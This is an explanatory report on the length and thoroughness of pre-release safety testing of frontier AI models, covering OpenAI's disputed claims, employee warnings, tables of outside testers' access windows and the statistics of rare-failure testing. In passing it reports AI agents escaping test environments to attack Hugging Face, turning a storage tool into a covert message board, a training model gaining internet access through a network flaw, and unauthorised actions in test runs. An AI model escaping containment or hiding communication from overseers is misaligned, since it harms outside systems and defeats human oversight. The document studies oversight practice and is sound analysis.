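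OpenAI does not say how long these other four organisations worked, or how long its own staff spent on any of the tests.

"Days" and "15 days" can both be correct, mainly because METR's figure covers only METR. An employee repeating tests on the final version may have had three days, and another outside group may have had five, without making the system card wrong. The newspaper's sources were also speaking about new models in general, and some may have had GPT-4.5 in mind, which METR had only seven days to test earlier that year. Someone used to several months of testing could also describe fifteen days as "days". One of the eight sources may even have worked for METR, though there is no evidence either way.

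The comparison with GPT-4.5 also slightly favors OpenAI. METR had roughly twice as long to test o3 as it had to test GPT-4.5, so the available figures do not show that every tester got less time with each new model.

### "Our most rigorous safety program to date"

OpenAI wrote in the launch post, "We stress tested both models with our most rigorous safety program to date." Most of this wording fits the testing that was reported. OpenAI did run many tests, and "stress tested" is a reasonable description of them, since the company had used the term in the GPT-4 system card for methods for finding edge cases and other ways a model can fail. "Both models" is accurate too, because OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini. METR had tested only earlier checkpoints, but OpenAI did not claim that every tester had seen the final version.

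"To date" covers every model OpenAI had released until then, including GPT-4, which had six months of testing. Whether the claim is true depends on what "most rigorous" and, above all, "safety program" mean.

If "safety program" means everything a company does to make a model safe, the sentence in the launch post may well be true, and nobody has shown it to be false. OpenAI had completely rebuilt its safety training data and added examples of requests to refuse, on biological threats, malicious software and jailbreaks. It had also trained a separate model to monitor conversations for biological risks and introduced the simulated networks as a new test of hacking. The first models it released under its revised safety framework were o3 and o4-mini. Nothing the Financial Times's sources reportedly said about the time and thoroughness of testing contradicts this, because a company can cut its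 testing time while it improves its training data and monitoring.

OpenAI's wording makes this broad reading somewhat strained, however. It is hard to "stress test" a model with training data. The new data and the monitor appear in the paragraph before the sentence, while the sentence itself opens a paragraph about evaluations and is followed directly by the results for the three risk categories. The text therefore supports reading "safety program" as a program of tests.

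A testing program with more parts is not necessarily more rigorous. On OpenAI's tests of refusals and jailbreaks, the new models performed about as well as o1, the previous large reasoning model. That is respectable for a more capable model, but it does not show that the rebuilt data made o3 safer than o1. The revised framework is also slightly awkward evidence, because OpenAI published it the day before the release. The published version can hardly have guided most of the testing, although staff had presumably been working from drafts.

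On the narrower reading, OpenAI claimed that it had tested o3 and o4-mini more thoroughly than any of its earlier models. The tester who said that safety testing used to be "more thorough" contradicts this, and if that person was right about the program as a whole, the claim is false. METR's complaint about a relatively short time is weaker evidence against the claim, because the program could have been more rigorous overall even if one outside partner was rushed.

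OpenAI would have a decent answer if o3's testing were compared with GPT-4's. The automated tests it described for GPT-4 measured how often the model produced things like hate speech or advice on self-harm. Two years later, OpenAI was also asking its models 350 questions about problems in virology experiments and having them attack simulated networks. The o3 program plausibly included many more structured tests than GPT-4's, and much harder ones, but people plausibly had more time to explore GPT-4 and to check whether the fixes worked.

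The comparison with o1 and o3-mini is harder for outsiders to judge, because OpenAI had released both within the previous few months and had already run some of the same structured tests on them. In this comparison, a few additional tests of o3 might have to make up for any loss of testing time.

If OpenAI had claimed only its "most extensive automated testing to date", the eight sources would have had little to object to, and the company could probably have supported the claim with its own records.

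## What have employees said about testing before other launches?

Others at OpenAI said they were rushed both before and after the complaints about o3's testing. In 2024 employees said they had one week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. In 2026 two employees said they had warned executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests, and that the executives had put the release date first. Both accounts rest partly on anonymous sources, but they are better supported than the Financial Times report of "just days", because OpenAI confirmed the one-week figure in 2024 and reporters saw some of the messages in 2026.

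### One week for GPT-4o

The Washington Post first reported in July 2024, two months after GPT-4o came out, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol. The article, which the Sun Journal reprinted, cited three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and the tests had to be finished before then.

The protocol was part of the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, adopted in 2023, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to use it. It called for human evaluators, some with doctorates in biology, and for outside auditors if the risks looked high enough. Testers finished the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from employees. Before testing started, OpenAI invited staff to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the model. One of the three people said "We basically failed at the process"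 and complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The complaint is milder in one way, since the critics don't seem to have thought the model was dangerous and nobody claimed that OpenAI should have stopped the release. But if a company rushes a test it is almost sure to pass, its staff may reasonably wonder what it will do with a model that might fail.

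Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in one week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". His team was rethinking its approach, he said, because this was "just not the best way to do it".

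His account also shows how much his team prepared before that week. In April, seeing that time would be short, he agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team did "dry runs" in the last few weeks and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Testers can do a lot more in a week with that sort of preparation than without it.

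The fallback plan also makes the party look less bad. OpenAI could launch an older version that day whatever the tests found, so inviting people did not mean assuming that the new version would pass. But because the plan protected the launch date, the test results could affect only which version went out. A clearly alarming result would have been easy to act on, but with an ambiguous one, testers would have had to persuade executives to switch to an older version at the last minute, with hardly any time to investigate further. The team had also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

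Both sides accept that the tests took a week, so the open question is whether that was enough. To answer it, an outsider would need to know which tests gave doubtful results, what the testers did about them, and how long the advisory group had. The person who said "we basically failed" and the colleague who denied that they had "skirted" the tests may agree on most of the facts, since a team can run every test on its list and still have too little time to think about the results.

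Two former employees made related complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who left in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders left before the GPT-4o tests, and Leike was writing about priorities in general, so their statements support the broader charge about the company's approach to safety more than the specific one about those tests.

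Before the Post's article appeared, OpenAI wrote in its safety update of 21 May 2024 that for its next frontier model it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". Held repeated in July that the company had committed to allocating more time. The people who spoke to the Financial Times nine months later evidently thought it had not kept this promise. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't usually publish how long its in-house tests take.

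### Seventy experts and a one-week test

Other outlets broadened the Post's claim. The Post had written about one new protocol for catastrophic risks, but the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* both reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety testing into a week, which suggests all of its safety testing.

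The reported testing time can't have covered all the testing, because the first of the more than 70 outside experts OpenAI cited in its May update began red-teaming in early March. They could start on unfinished checkpoints because a weakness in an early version is worth knowing about even if the final version doesn't have it.

The one-week protocol, by contrast, produced a scorecard of catastrophic risks to inform the leaders' release decision, so it had to test the version they meant to release. The team could rehearse the tests beforehand but could not get those scores until that version existed.

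So OpenAI could truthfully say that it had tested GPT-4o for months with dozens of outsiders, even if its employees had a week. Held's phrase, "extensive internal and external" tests, covers both kinds of work, but a reader would not guess from it that OpenAI hurried the part most directly concerned with catastrophe. Someone who knew only about the week would badly underestimate how many people had looked at the model.

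### The warnings of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. The Straits Times and DT Next also carried the article, under the headline *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

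This complaint differs from the one in 2024, when employees thought that hurried tests of GPT-4o might miss a danger in the model. By 2026 the models were agents that could use tools and act on their own for long periods, and a test could itself do damage if the model got out of its closed environment. The July attack happened during a test, before any release. A company that runs a great many such tests could fairly call its program extensive and still not supervise them enough.

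The reporters saw messages in which employees raised these concerns, so the evidence for the warnings isn't only what people remember. The article is less clear about whether the reporters also saw the executives' reply or heard about it from employees. The article does not name the executives or the models. The employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, but this does not prove that either man wrote the reply. The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

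Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, replied that OpenAI takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He said the company continued to develop its security practices but recognised "a need to move faster", and that it had slowed some of its AI development. This is partly a concession, but it leaves out what the executives wrote back to the two employees, and why.

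OpenAI has partly acknowledged that better monitoring might have helped prevent the attack. In its technical report on the incident, it wrote that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Among other things, the agents had turned a software storage tool into a makeshift message board, and later used an unknown flaw in the same tool to reach the internet. With closer monitoring, someone would plausibly have noticed this sooner. But OpenAI was writing with hindsight, and the two employees may have been worried about something else.

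Later that autumn David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take as much care as he thinks necessary. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that he described the problem as cultural, so his essay is better evidence that OpenAI hurries in general than that any particular test was given too little time.

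### The releases that OpenAI delayed

OpenAI answered Robinson that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". In 2026 it did this several times.

On 7 August the company announced it was delaying the release of GPT-6 Astra while it strengthened its security (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for customers, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to TechSpot, much of the research in which Astra could run code or reach the internet stayed suspended until it met new rules on isolation and logging. Astra was released on 3 September, just under four weeks after the announcement.

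On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's account. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its researchers had raised.

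OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers objected to the model. This is the best evidence that the company does not always put release dates ahead of researchers' objections. Customers waited another seven weeks for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November.

These delays don't refute the two employees, because they all came after the attack on Hugging Face and the emails came months before it. By August, fifteen state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it may have broken the law, and members of Congress were demanding answers. Another accident would have been very expensive, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious. We therefore learn less from these delays about what the company does without such scrutiny. A small example from a quieter time is OpenAI's decision in 2024 to hold back some of GPT-4o's audio and video features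 to continue its safety work. The Decoder reported that the voice function would not arrive until the autumn.

OpenAI says the change will last. In November, according to IT之家, it described a requirement for stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training and admitted that its new measures slow releases. That summary gives no figure for the delay.

Brockman has given his view only indirectly, in *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay about the whole industry that he and Sam Altman published on 30 November. They argue that competition drives progress and gives people choice, but that companies should have to show sufficient safeguards before they pass certain levels of capability. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports their statement that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that OpenAI often makes safety decisions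 without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If waiting puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, its executives had a motive for pressing on earlier in the year, but that doesn't tell us what they actually wrote.

### Why testing gets squeezed

In the accounts from both 2024 and 2026, the company had a release date before it had the test results. This need not involve bad intent, because other parts of a company need a date to plan around the launch.

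The final tests need the final model, so they come last, and any earlier delay shortens them. Suppose a company allows eight weeks for training and four for testing, and announces a release in twelve weeks. If training takes eleven weeks, it has run over by less than 40 percent, but the testers have lost three quarters of their time, without anyone having decided that testing should take one week. To get the four weeks back, somebody has to argue for a delay, and that person will usually be a tester who hasn't found anything wrong yet because the tests haven't started.

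Executives also see the downsides of waiting much more clearly than the benefits. A late launch shows up in revenue and in the press. Three extra weeks of testing look like a waste if they find nothing, and if the company skips them, nobody learns what they would have found until later, if at all. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* makes a similar point about how hard it is to measure a disaster that didn't happen.

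Competition makes this worse, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described a "three-horse race" with Google and Anthropic, according to The Vanguard, and said that a small team had built the coding agent Codex in a seven-week sprint. He also said that many people at OpenAI work on safety and that most of their work goes unpublished. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce the adjustment. The provision is about safeguards and doesn't mention shortening tests. Competition is also a convenient explanation for any company to give, because it shifts some of the blame to rivals.

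Launches have also become more frequent. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it could sometimes improve a model without a major new training run. A company that releases four models a year can't spend six months on the final tests of each one unless the tests overlap.

Finally, some people in the industry think the most useful testing happens after release. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in 2023. "You have to get it out and test it with people" (quoted in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). Robinson describes a similar approach at OpenAI, called "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system and then strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. This approach has real merit when the problems are rude answers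 or wrong facts, since millions of users will find things that no test team would. It works badly for the harms that the safety frameworks are about, because updating a model can't undo help it has already given with a biological weapon.

A company can make testing less dependent on the launch date and still keep a schedule. OpenAI partly did this with its fallback version of GPT-4o. The company's newer requirement for evidence during training might help more, because finding a problem partway through leaves time to fix it. But the final version still needs its own tests, and the time for those can still be cut short.

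### Why nearly all the accounts are about OpenAI

Public complaints by employees about rushed testing come almost entirely from OpenAI. The closest example from Anthropic is safety researcher Mrinank Sharma's resignation in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) reported that he wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", which is not a claim about how long anyone had to test a model. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at xAI's competitor OpenAI, called the release of one of xAI's Grok models "utterly reckless" because it came without a public system card or thorough safety evaluations. Staff at Google and Meta do not seem to have given an account like the one about GPT-4o.

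Other companies do not necessarily take their time either. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from test environments and attacked outside computers, according to the Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the newspaper that this was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", but that the others were not much better.

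OpenAI may rush more than other companies do, but there are other possible explanations. It makes the best-known product, so the press covers its internal disputes, and reporters who have covered several of them will have sources there. It also published a detailed testing procedure early on. Employees can only say that a company "failed at the process" if it has set one out, so staff at a company with vaguer promises would have less to point to.

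Confidentiality agreements probably keep many employees' accounts from the public at every company. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public about risks despite such agreements. The employees who do speak may not be typical. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. By 2026 unease about speed appeared more widespread, as 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

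That figure comes from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. They write that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals, but that former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Their description of the earlier period is more favourable to OpenAI than the account the Times's sources gave, although an executive can allow an objection and then ignore it. OpenAI maintains that it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and the three dispute this. Balesni feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to break with METR. So far it has not, and in November it named METR as one of the four organisations whose staff would work inside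 the company.

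## How much time have outside testers had?

Outside testers have typically had about a week with a new model, judging by the testing periods that have been published. These range from three working days to four weeks. The figures cover only outside testing, but they are easier to compare than the employees' accounts because they come from named organisations and often include exact dates.

### The published access windows

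The fullest public list is *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which Michael Chen compiled in 2026 for his Substack newsletter. He had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 do the research, then checked and corrected some of the entries. He advises readers who need verified figures to consult the original documents. The list ends in April 2026, and SecureBio's work on two later OpenAI models extends it to November.

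Lengths in the table are calendar days from the first date to the last, except where the source gives only a description.

| Model | Tester | First access | End of testing, or release | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | Tests ended 9 September | 12 days | Chen, quoting METR |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | Tests ended 9 September | 6 days | Chen, quoting METR |
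| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | "a single week" for most of the work | Chen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | A week before release | Released 27 February 2025 | 7 days | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | Released 16 April 2025 | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI; Chen, quoting METR |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | Preliminary results 1 August; released 7 August | 22 days to the results, 28 to the release | Chen, citing METR |
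| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | Released 29 September | 7 days at most | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | Draft report 14 November | 10 days | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | Released 24 November | 8 days | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | Released 24 November 2025 | "a one-week window" | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
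| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | Released 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | Chen, citing Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | Released 5 February 2026 | "a one-week window" | Chen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | Released 5 February | Less than 12 days | Chen, citing Anthropic and Apollo |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | Tests ended 9 April | 7 days | OpenAI |
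| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | – | Released 3 September 2026 | 6 days (4 business days) | NPR, quoting SecureBio |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 26 October 2026 | Final report 13 November; released 17 November | 18 days to the report, 22 to the release | SecureBio |

Some of these lengths depend on whether you count the first day. Chen counts it when he gives eight days for 2 to 9 April, but not when he gives six for 3 to 9 September. A weekend also takes up a larger share of a short window. SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, and METR's time with o1-preview included five.

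OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 "spanned 15 days", while METR, as Chen quotes it, wrote that it had worked "over only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so both may describe the same period. If so, METR had more time than the eleven working days that fit into 15 calendar days. METR may also have counted time spent on analysis after its access ended.

The evidence in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet row is the weakest. METR says most of the work took "a single week", but doesn't say that this week came before the model's release in February 2025. Its report is dated 4 April, more than a month after the release.

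For Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. It told Anthropic that developing the experiments it wanted would take significant time, and it decided not to give a formal assessment. According to Chen, Apollo tested for less than the twelve days between its first access and the launch. A reader who saw only Apollo's name in a list of testers could easily assume it had reached a conclusion about the model.

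### Have the windows become shorter?

At least ten of the sixteen windows lasted eight days or less, and only three lasted more than two weeks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers continue to get "days rather than weeks". That broadly fits these windows, though it describes the government institutes and SecureBio better than METR, which had several weeks with GPT-5 and probably with o3.

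But METR got more time with OpenAI's models over the course of less than a year. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5 the following February, at least 15 with o3 that spring and four weeks with GPT-5 in the summer. Part of the increase came after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was cutting its testing time. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that OpenAI had given outside testers much more access to GPT-5 than usual, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. She credited this access and improved methods for "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models".

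GPT-5's four weeks come to 20 working days, the period that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats as appropriate in most cases. METR may not have tested for all of that time, since its evaluation took three weeks and Chen could not tell whether METR kept its access until the release. METR shared its preliminary results six days before the release, which gave OpenAI a little time to react to them.

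After GPT-5 the testing windows became shorter again, and none reached two weeks until SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. This is only weak evidence of a decline, because most of the later rows involve other testers and many involve another company. SecureBio's three windows lasted seven, six and then 18 days, though the last includes time spent writing the final report.

There can also be good reasons for a shorter window. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a modest improvement on GPT-5. METR estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people 2 hours and 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. A tester who examined the previous model three months earlier doesn't have to start from scratch. Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest that basic access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities calls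 for more. But somebody has to decide that an update is minor before the outside tests have finished, when the developer has most of the evidence.

All the testing windows in the table are much shorter than the "several months" that the Financial Times's sources remembered. However, the table begins in August 2024, and the months of red-teaming for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are hard to compare with its entries. Many individual experts took part in that red-teaming, whereas most rows in the table describe one organisation running its own tests.

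Longer red-teaming has also continued. Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing several checkpoints of GPT-5, with more than 70 experts, according to the system card, as quoted by Chen. He points out that Microsoft, as OpenAI's largest investor, is not an independent third party. Google reported in 2024 that outside groups had access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", which may have been longer than most of the windows in the table or about as long as the longest.

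### What happens during ten days

An access window includes time the tester spends waiting. METR's dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max illustrates this, because it records when METR received each item.

METR got an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it got access to a version with visible reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem, and sent OpenAI a list of questions. Among other things, METR needed to know whether the company had trained the model in a way that might lead it to hide its abilities. METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November and the most critical answers on 10 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November.

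METR describes this as an evaluation "over two weeks". But METR collected its results after the notice about the bug, except for those that clearly refer to the early checkpoint. It must therefore have collected the other results in the draft in about two days, and any it added afterwards in the five days before it published the report on 19 November.

The earlier days were still useful. METR went through many of the early checkpoint's failed attempts by hand to see whether the model had really failed or the task was broken, and it later recalculated the score without seven problematic tasks. It could also repeat its main measurement quickly because it had a suite of about 170 tasks ready to run, so OpenAI's argument that automation saves time applies to an outside tester here too. But automation does little to shorten the wait for OpenAI's answers, and METR relied on those answers for several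 of its assumptions.

### The same hours, but fewer chances to follow up

If one organisation has five people test a model for one week, and another has one person test it for five weeks, both spend 200 hours, assuming a 40-hour week.

Suppose five people test a model for one week, while another person tests it alone for five weeks. On the first Wednesday, both the team and the lone tester notice that the model has done suspiciously well on a hacking task. It may have a dangerous ability, or it may have found the solution in a file that the testers accidentally left accessible. They ask the developer for the training details that would help them decide. If the reply takes three working days, as the most critical answers METR received did in November 2025, it arrives on Monday. The team finished on Friday, so it can only report that the result is uncertain. The lone tester has almost four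 weeks left to remove the file, rerun the task, try a harder version and ask for a corrected checkpoint if something looks wrong.

If nothing surprising had happened, the group of five might have done the better job. Five people can include a biologist and a security specialist, and they can work on separate questions at once. Extra people help most when the questions don't depend on each other, but testers mainly need more days when each test depends on the result of the last one.

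Charnock and colleagues write that a longer testing period lets testers design methods for the particular model, adapt and debug their tests, and run them again. They also acknowledge that the developer has to assign employees to support the testers for longer, and that a long evaluation may interfere with the release schedule.

Testers also need enough computing power, and the length of the testing window doesn't show how much they had. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) on each attempt at a task. That was the highest limit in any of its evaluations, though METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. AI companies have supplied METR with tokens as well as access. A tester with a small token allowance or a slow connection to the model could spend much of a four-week window waiting for runs to finish.

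A tester can also know a company's models better than a short testing period suggests. UK AISI had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. That same month, Anthropic said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information. A week of testing under such an arrangement is probably more useful than a week with an unfamiliar developer.

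### The windows that nobody has published

Chen included a model only if he could find at least an approximate length for its outside testing. He warns that many other models had outside tests of undisclosed length, so his list may not be representative. The list also doesn't cover in-house testing, which is probably the larger part of the work.

It is hard to know whether short testing periods are overrepresented or underrepresented in the published reports. A tester who had too little time has a reason to mention it, as a caution about the results, but a company that allowed a tester only two days has little reason to publicize that.

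OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives the exact dates of SecureBio's biology tests, but the next section describes CAISI's biology tests on the same model without any dates. METR doesn't say how long it had access to the materials for its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, though it lists what it received: the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to OpenAI's coding software and answers to a questionnaire.

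A table of access windows also leaves out testers who got no access before the release. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its September 2026 release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which relies on a Financial Times report citing people familiar with the matter. The institute had been allowed to test the previous version, Mythos 5. Weeks before the new release, it had reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests. These events may explain the refusal, but Ticong leaves the question open. The institute was among the named testers of Mythos 5.2 in November.

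METR has also begun some work on a different schedule. It lists two broader risk assessment exercises in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. The second was longer than any window in the table.

### "Extensive" and "rigorous" beside the number of days

For three of the models in the table, OpenAI's own description of the testing can be set beside a published window.

OpenAI called its safety evaluations of GPT-4.5 "extensive", referring to all of its evaluations together. METR, an outside tester, had access to an earlier checkpoint rather than the finished model, for one week that included five working days.

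OpenAI has described testing as rigorous for two models whose published outside testing windows differed by a factor of almost five. It called GPT-5 "rigorously tested", and METR had 28 days to test that model. For GPT-6 Astra, it wrote of "rigorous internal and external testing", and SecureBio had six days, including a weekend.

The comparison is rough. The sentence about Astra concerned protections against misuse in hacking, while SecureBio tests biology. UK AISI and Apollo also tested that model, and one of them may have had it considerably longer. Still, a reader could not have told from the word "rigorous" alone which of the two models an outside tester had for four weeks.

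Anthropic disclosed more about Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Chen, the model's system card described the arrangement with outside testers as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround".

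## Does a shorter test find less?

A shorter test sometimes finds less, depending on the kind of problem. A few days may be enough to find a failure that shows up only once in a thousand attempts, because computers can make thousands of attempts at once. Testers need longer to work out why a model failed, improve the test and try again. The week or so that outside testers typically get therefore limits this work more than it limits the search for rare failures.

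### Making many attempts

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone tries a certain kind of request. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n attempts all miss the problem is (1 − p)^n. If the model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, 300 attempts have a 74% chance of missing the problem, and 3,000 have a 5% chance.

Testers don't know the failure rate p beforehand, but if they see no failures in n attempts, they can calculate a 95% upper bound on it. This bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing no failures is 5%, the conventional threshold for a surprising result. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives roughly p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, that of 1 − p is about −p.

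After 300 attempts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%. If people use the model a million times a day for requests like those in the test, a limit of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, since 3/n is only an upper limit. Testers would need three million attempts without a failure to lower that limit to one failure a day.

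The calculation depends on the number of attempts, not the number of days. If one attempt takes ten minutes, a single copy of the model needs about three weeks to make 3,000 attempts, while a hundred copies need five hours. For this kind of testing, OpenAI gave the Financial Times a good answer when it said it had automated some of its tests. A critic should ask how many attempts the company made.

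Companies do run automated tests on this scale. OpenAI's simulation for GPT-6 Astra covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a kind of misbehaviour never appeared in that many tasks, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.0056%, or 56 cases a day at a million uses a day.

These bounds hold only if the test resembles real use and the testers recognise failures. Testing 3,000 rewordings of the same 30 requests gives much less information than testing 3,000 different requests. An attacker will also search for a request that works instead of picking one at random. If the scoring software detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in its system card, noting that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

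### Understanding the failures

A model may fail a test of a dangerous ability because it can't do the task, or because the task is broken or the scaffold limited the model. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and half of its 60 failures come from faults in the setup. With those faults fixed, it might solve as many as 70. Running the original test ten more times would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct for the faults. To get a more accurate score, somebody has to read through the failures, fix the setup and run the tasks again, perhaps several times.

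METR faced this problem in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which it had access to for six days. On tests of autonomy and AI research, METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated. However, METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, because they seemed strong at reasoning and planning, and small changes to the scaffold had raised their scores substantially. Even after those changes, many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

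If a few days of adjustments raise a score substantially, a few more days might raise it again. Testers can begin to treat a score as a ceiling only when further adjustments barely raise it, and METR's access ended before that point. More copies of the model would not have solved the problem, because METR first had to find out what to change. o1-preview was a new kind of model, so a scaffold built for older ones may have suited it badly. Nobody knows how many more days METR would have needed. Testers reportedly found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, which may be a similar case, although that account is anonymous.

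Analysis can also take longer than the launch schedule allows. METR published an evaluation of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31 January 2025, when customers already had both models. It gave more detail on the autonomy tests and added results on AI research tasks, but METR had tested an earlier checkpoint of o1 than the one OpenAI released. Such an update can help with the next model, but it comes too late to affect the current release.

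A developer testing its own model can run into the same difficulty. In one automated test of AI research ability, Anthropic more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's performance by replacing its standard scaffold with an experimental one. This made it harder to rule out that the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which is one of the company's thresholds. None of the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed thought Opus 4.6 could do this with current or near-future scaffolding, but some felt it might already be close if given powerful enough tools. Finding a scaffold that doubles the score may take much longer than running an automated test, which a company can do overnight.

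A short test can also find less simply because the testers leave some areas out. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work on GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI agreed to five business days, according to NPR, and in the end it got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Under its published principles, SecureBio discloses its access window and, if its access was insufficient, how this probably affected its judgement of the risk. Readers can learn more from such a statement than from the number of days alone.

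### Time pressure on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure". In the same document, the company calls its safety evaluation of the model "the most comprehensive we have yet attempted". Both descriptions may be accurate, since running more tests can leave less time for each one.

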